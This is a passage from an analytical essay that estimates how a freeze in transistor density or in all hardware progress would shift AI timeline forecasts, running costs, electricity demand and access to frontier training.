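A simplified version of the model shows how far that date depends on hardware. Take the midpoint of 2.5 years for algorithms, let spending start at $1 billion in 2025, let the economy grow 3% a year, and choose the compute requirement so that developers meet it in 2052. The freezes then give:

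| Freeze from 2025 | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2052 |
| Density, 8% a year | 2056 |
| Density, 25% a year | 2069 |
| All hardware | 2076 |

This version leaves out her limits on algorithmic progress, which would make the frozen dates later still. Spending reaches its ceiling around 2042, and after that the forecast depends mostly on hardware and algorithms.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rejects this, saying that the assumption didn't matter much because AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down. With Cotra's original numbers, Nostalgebraist had a point, since a freeze could move her date by up to 24 years. But her forecast of computing prices was fairly accurate even though density growth had slowed sharply, because she had forecast price-performance,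 not density.

Her largest error was in algorithms, where she expected about 30% progress a year and the actual rate was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median of 2043. John Crox later put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, which moved the date to 2030.

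Correcting the other drivers also makes the forecast much less dependent on density. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a 1.25-fold annual gain in density accounts for 9% of that growth on a log scale, and a 1.08-fold gain accounts for 3%. On a simple extrapolation from 2026, freezing density would delay a forecast date of 2030 by about five months at the higher rate and by less than two months at the lower one. Dates in the 2040s and 2050s depend heavily on Moore's law, but early dates depend little on it because spending is still growing and algorithms are still improving so fast.

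Epoch AI's 2023 model, which also combines spending, hardware and algorithms, had a median of 2029, so a density freeze would probably not have moved that median much either. It would have affected the model's late scenarios more, in which spending approaches its limit and developers have to wait for better hardware. A freeze would also have more effect on Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts for long tasks, which already include several years of slow growth in spending. Forecasts in which AI takes over software research and accelerates it on existing computers would not change, provided that this starts before a compute shortage can prevent it.

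### Running costs and electricity

AI would keep getting cheaper to use without denser chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of given ability about 3-fold a year. Better hardware multiplies that by 1.4, for a total of 4.2-fold a year. Over five years, the cost falls 1,300-fold without a freeze, 430-fold in the larger density freeze and 240-fold in a hardware freeze. A task that costs $100 today would then cost 8 cents, 23 cents or 41 cents. Few uses of AI would depend on the difference, though it would matter to a company that runs billions of such tasks.

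Operation would also make up a larger share of a data centre's cost, because owners would keep hardware longer. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Operation would account for 5% of the yearly cost if the owner had to replace everything after 2.4 years, and 22% if it all lasted 12 years. Cheap electricity would therefore be a bigger advantage in a hardware freeze than it is now.

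Freezing transistor density at its 2026 level would raise total electricity use if companies still built systems as fast as they would have without the freeze, but lower it if they kept to the same budget. Abilene, the site of OpenAI's 2026 training system, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts that year. Without a freeze, the 2030 system would be 63 times as fast as the 2026 one and would need about 23 gigawatts if operations per watt keep improving 1.34-fold a year. With the freeze, a system of the same speed would need about 36 gigawatts. A company with a fixed budget would buy less computing power in the freeze, and its smaller system would draw about 15 gigawatts.

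All of these are very large amounts of power for one training system, so electricity may limit the base case before chips do. With a fixed electricity supply, a developer's computing capacity would double every 2.4 years as chips became more efficient. Freezing density would lengthen the doubling time to 3.8 years if density would otherwise have grown 25% a year, but only to 3.0 years if it would have grown 13% a year, the recent pace for logic.

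### Who can afford frontier training

When hardware gets cheaper, smaller organisations can eventually afford what only the richest could once buy. A training system that cost $25 billion in 2026 would cost $4.6 billion five years later if its price fell 1.4-fold a year. It would cost $14 billion in the larger density freeze and still $25 billion in a hardware freeze. A university or a small country would then have little hope of catching up by waiting for prices to fall.

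Better algorithms reduce this problem, since a follower can reach the same ability with a smaller system. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and everyone can use the new methods. An organisation with $1 billion to spend could then match the ability of the 2026 system after 27 months. A density freeze would lengthen the wait to 32 months and a hardware freeze to 35, so the leaders would keep their advantage for only a little longer. The wait would be far longer if leading companies kept their methods secret.

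A freeze would also make existing chips more valuable. At present, a newcomer can buy the latest generation and get more for its money than companies that bought earlier. If new chips were no better than old ones, the companies that had bought the most during the boom would keep their lead for as long as their chips lasted. With flat budgets, a company that bought one large training system every two years would own six after 12 years, if it could power them all, while a newcomer with the same yearly budget would start with one. But if a company failed, buyers might be able to get its chips cheaply, and those chips would still be as good as new ones.

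### Computing power waiting for software

Computers can become powerful enough for a task long before anyone knows how to program them to do it. If someone then makes a breakthrough in software, they can use all that computing power immediately, and AI could improve suddenly. In 1998, by Moravec's figures, the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, while AI programs typically ran at a few hundred. Researchers could have used about 10,000 times as much computing power if someone had been willing to pay for it.

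A density freeze would limit how large such a gap could become. If researchers discovered a much better method in 2040, they could run it on a system 1,812 times as fast as the one of 2026 without a freeze, compared with 80 times in a density freeze and 16 times in a hardware freeze. With either freeze, they could also run fewer copies of the result. Kurzweil points out that once one computer has learned a skill, others can copy it, so the number of available computers determines how quickly a new ability spreads.

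Most of the growth in the next few years would happen even without Moore's law. In the base case, the largest training system becomes 45 times as fast between 2026 and 2029. Transistor density contributes a factor of 2, other hardware improvements a factor of 1.4, and spending a factor of 16.
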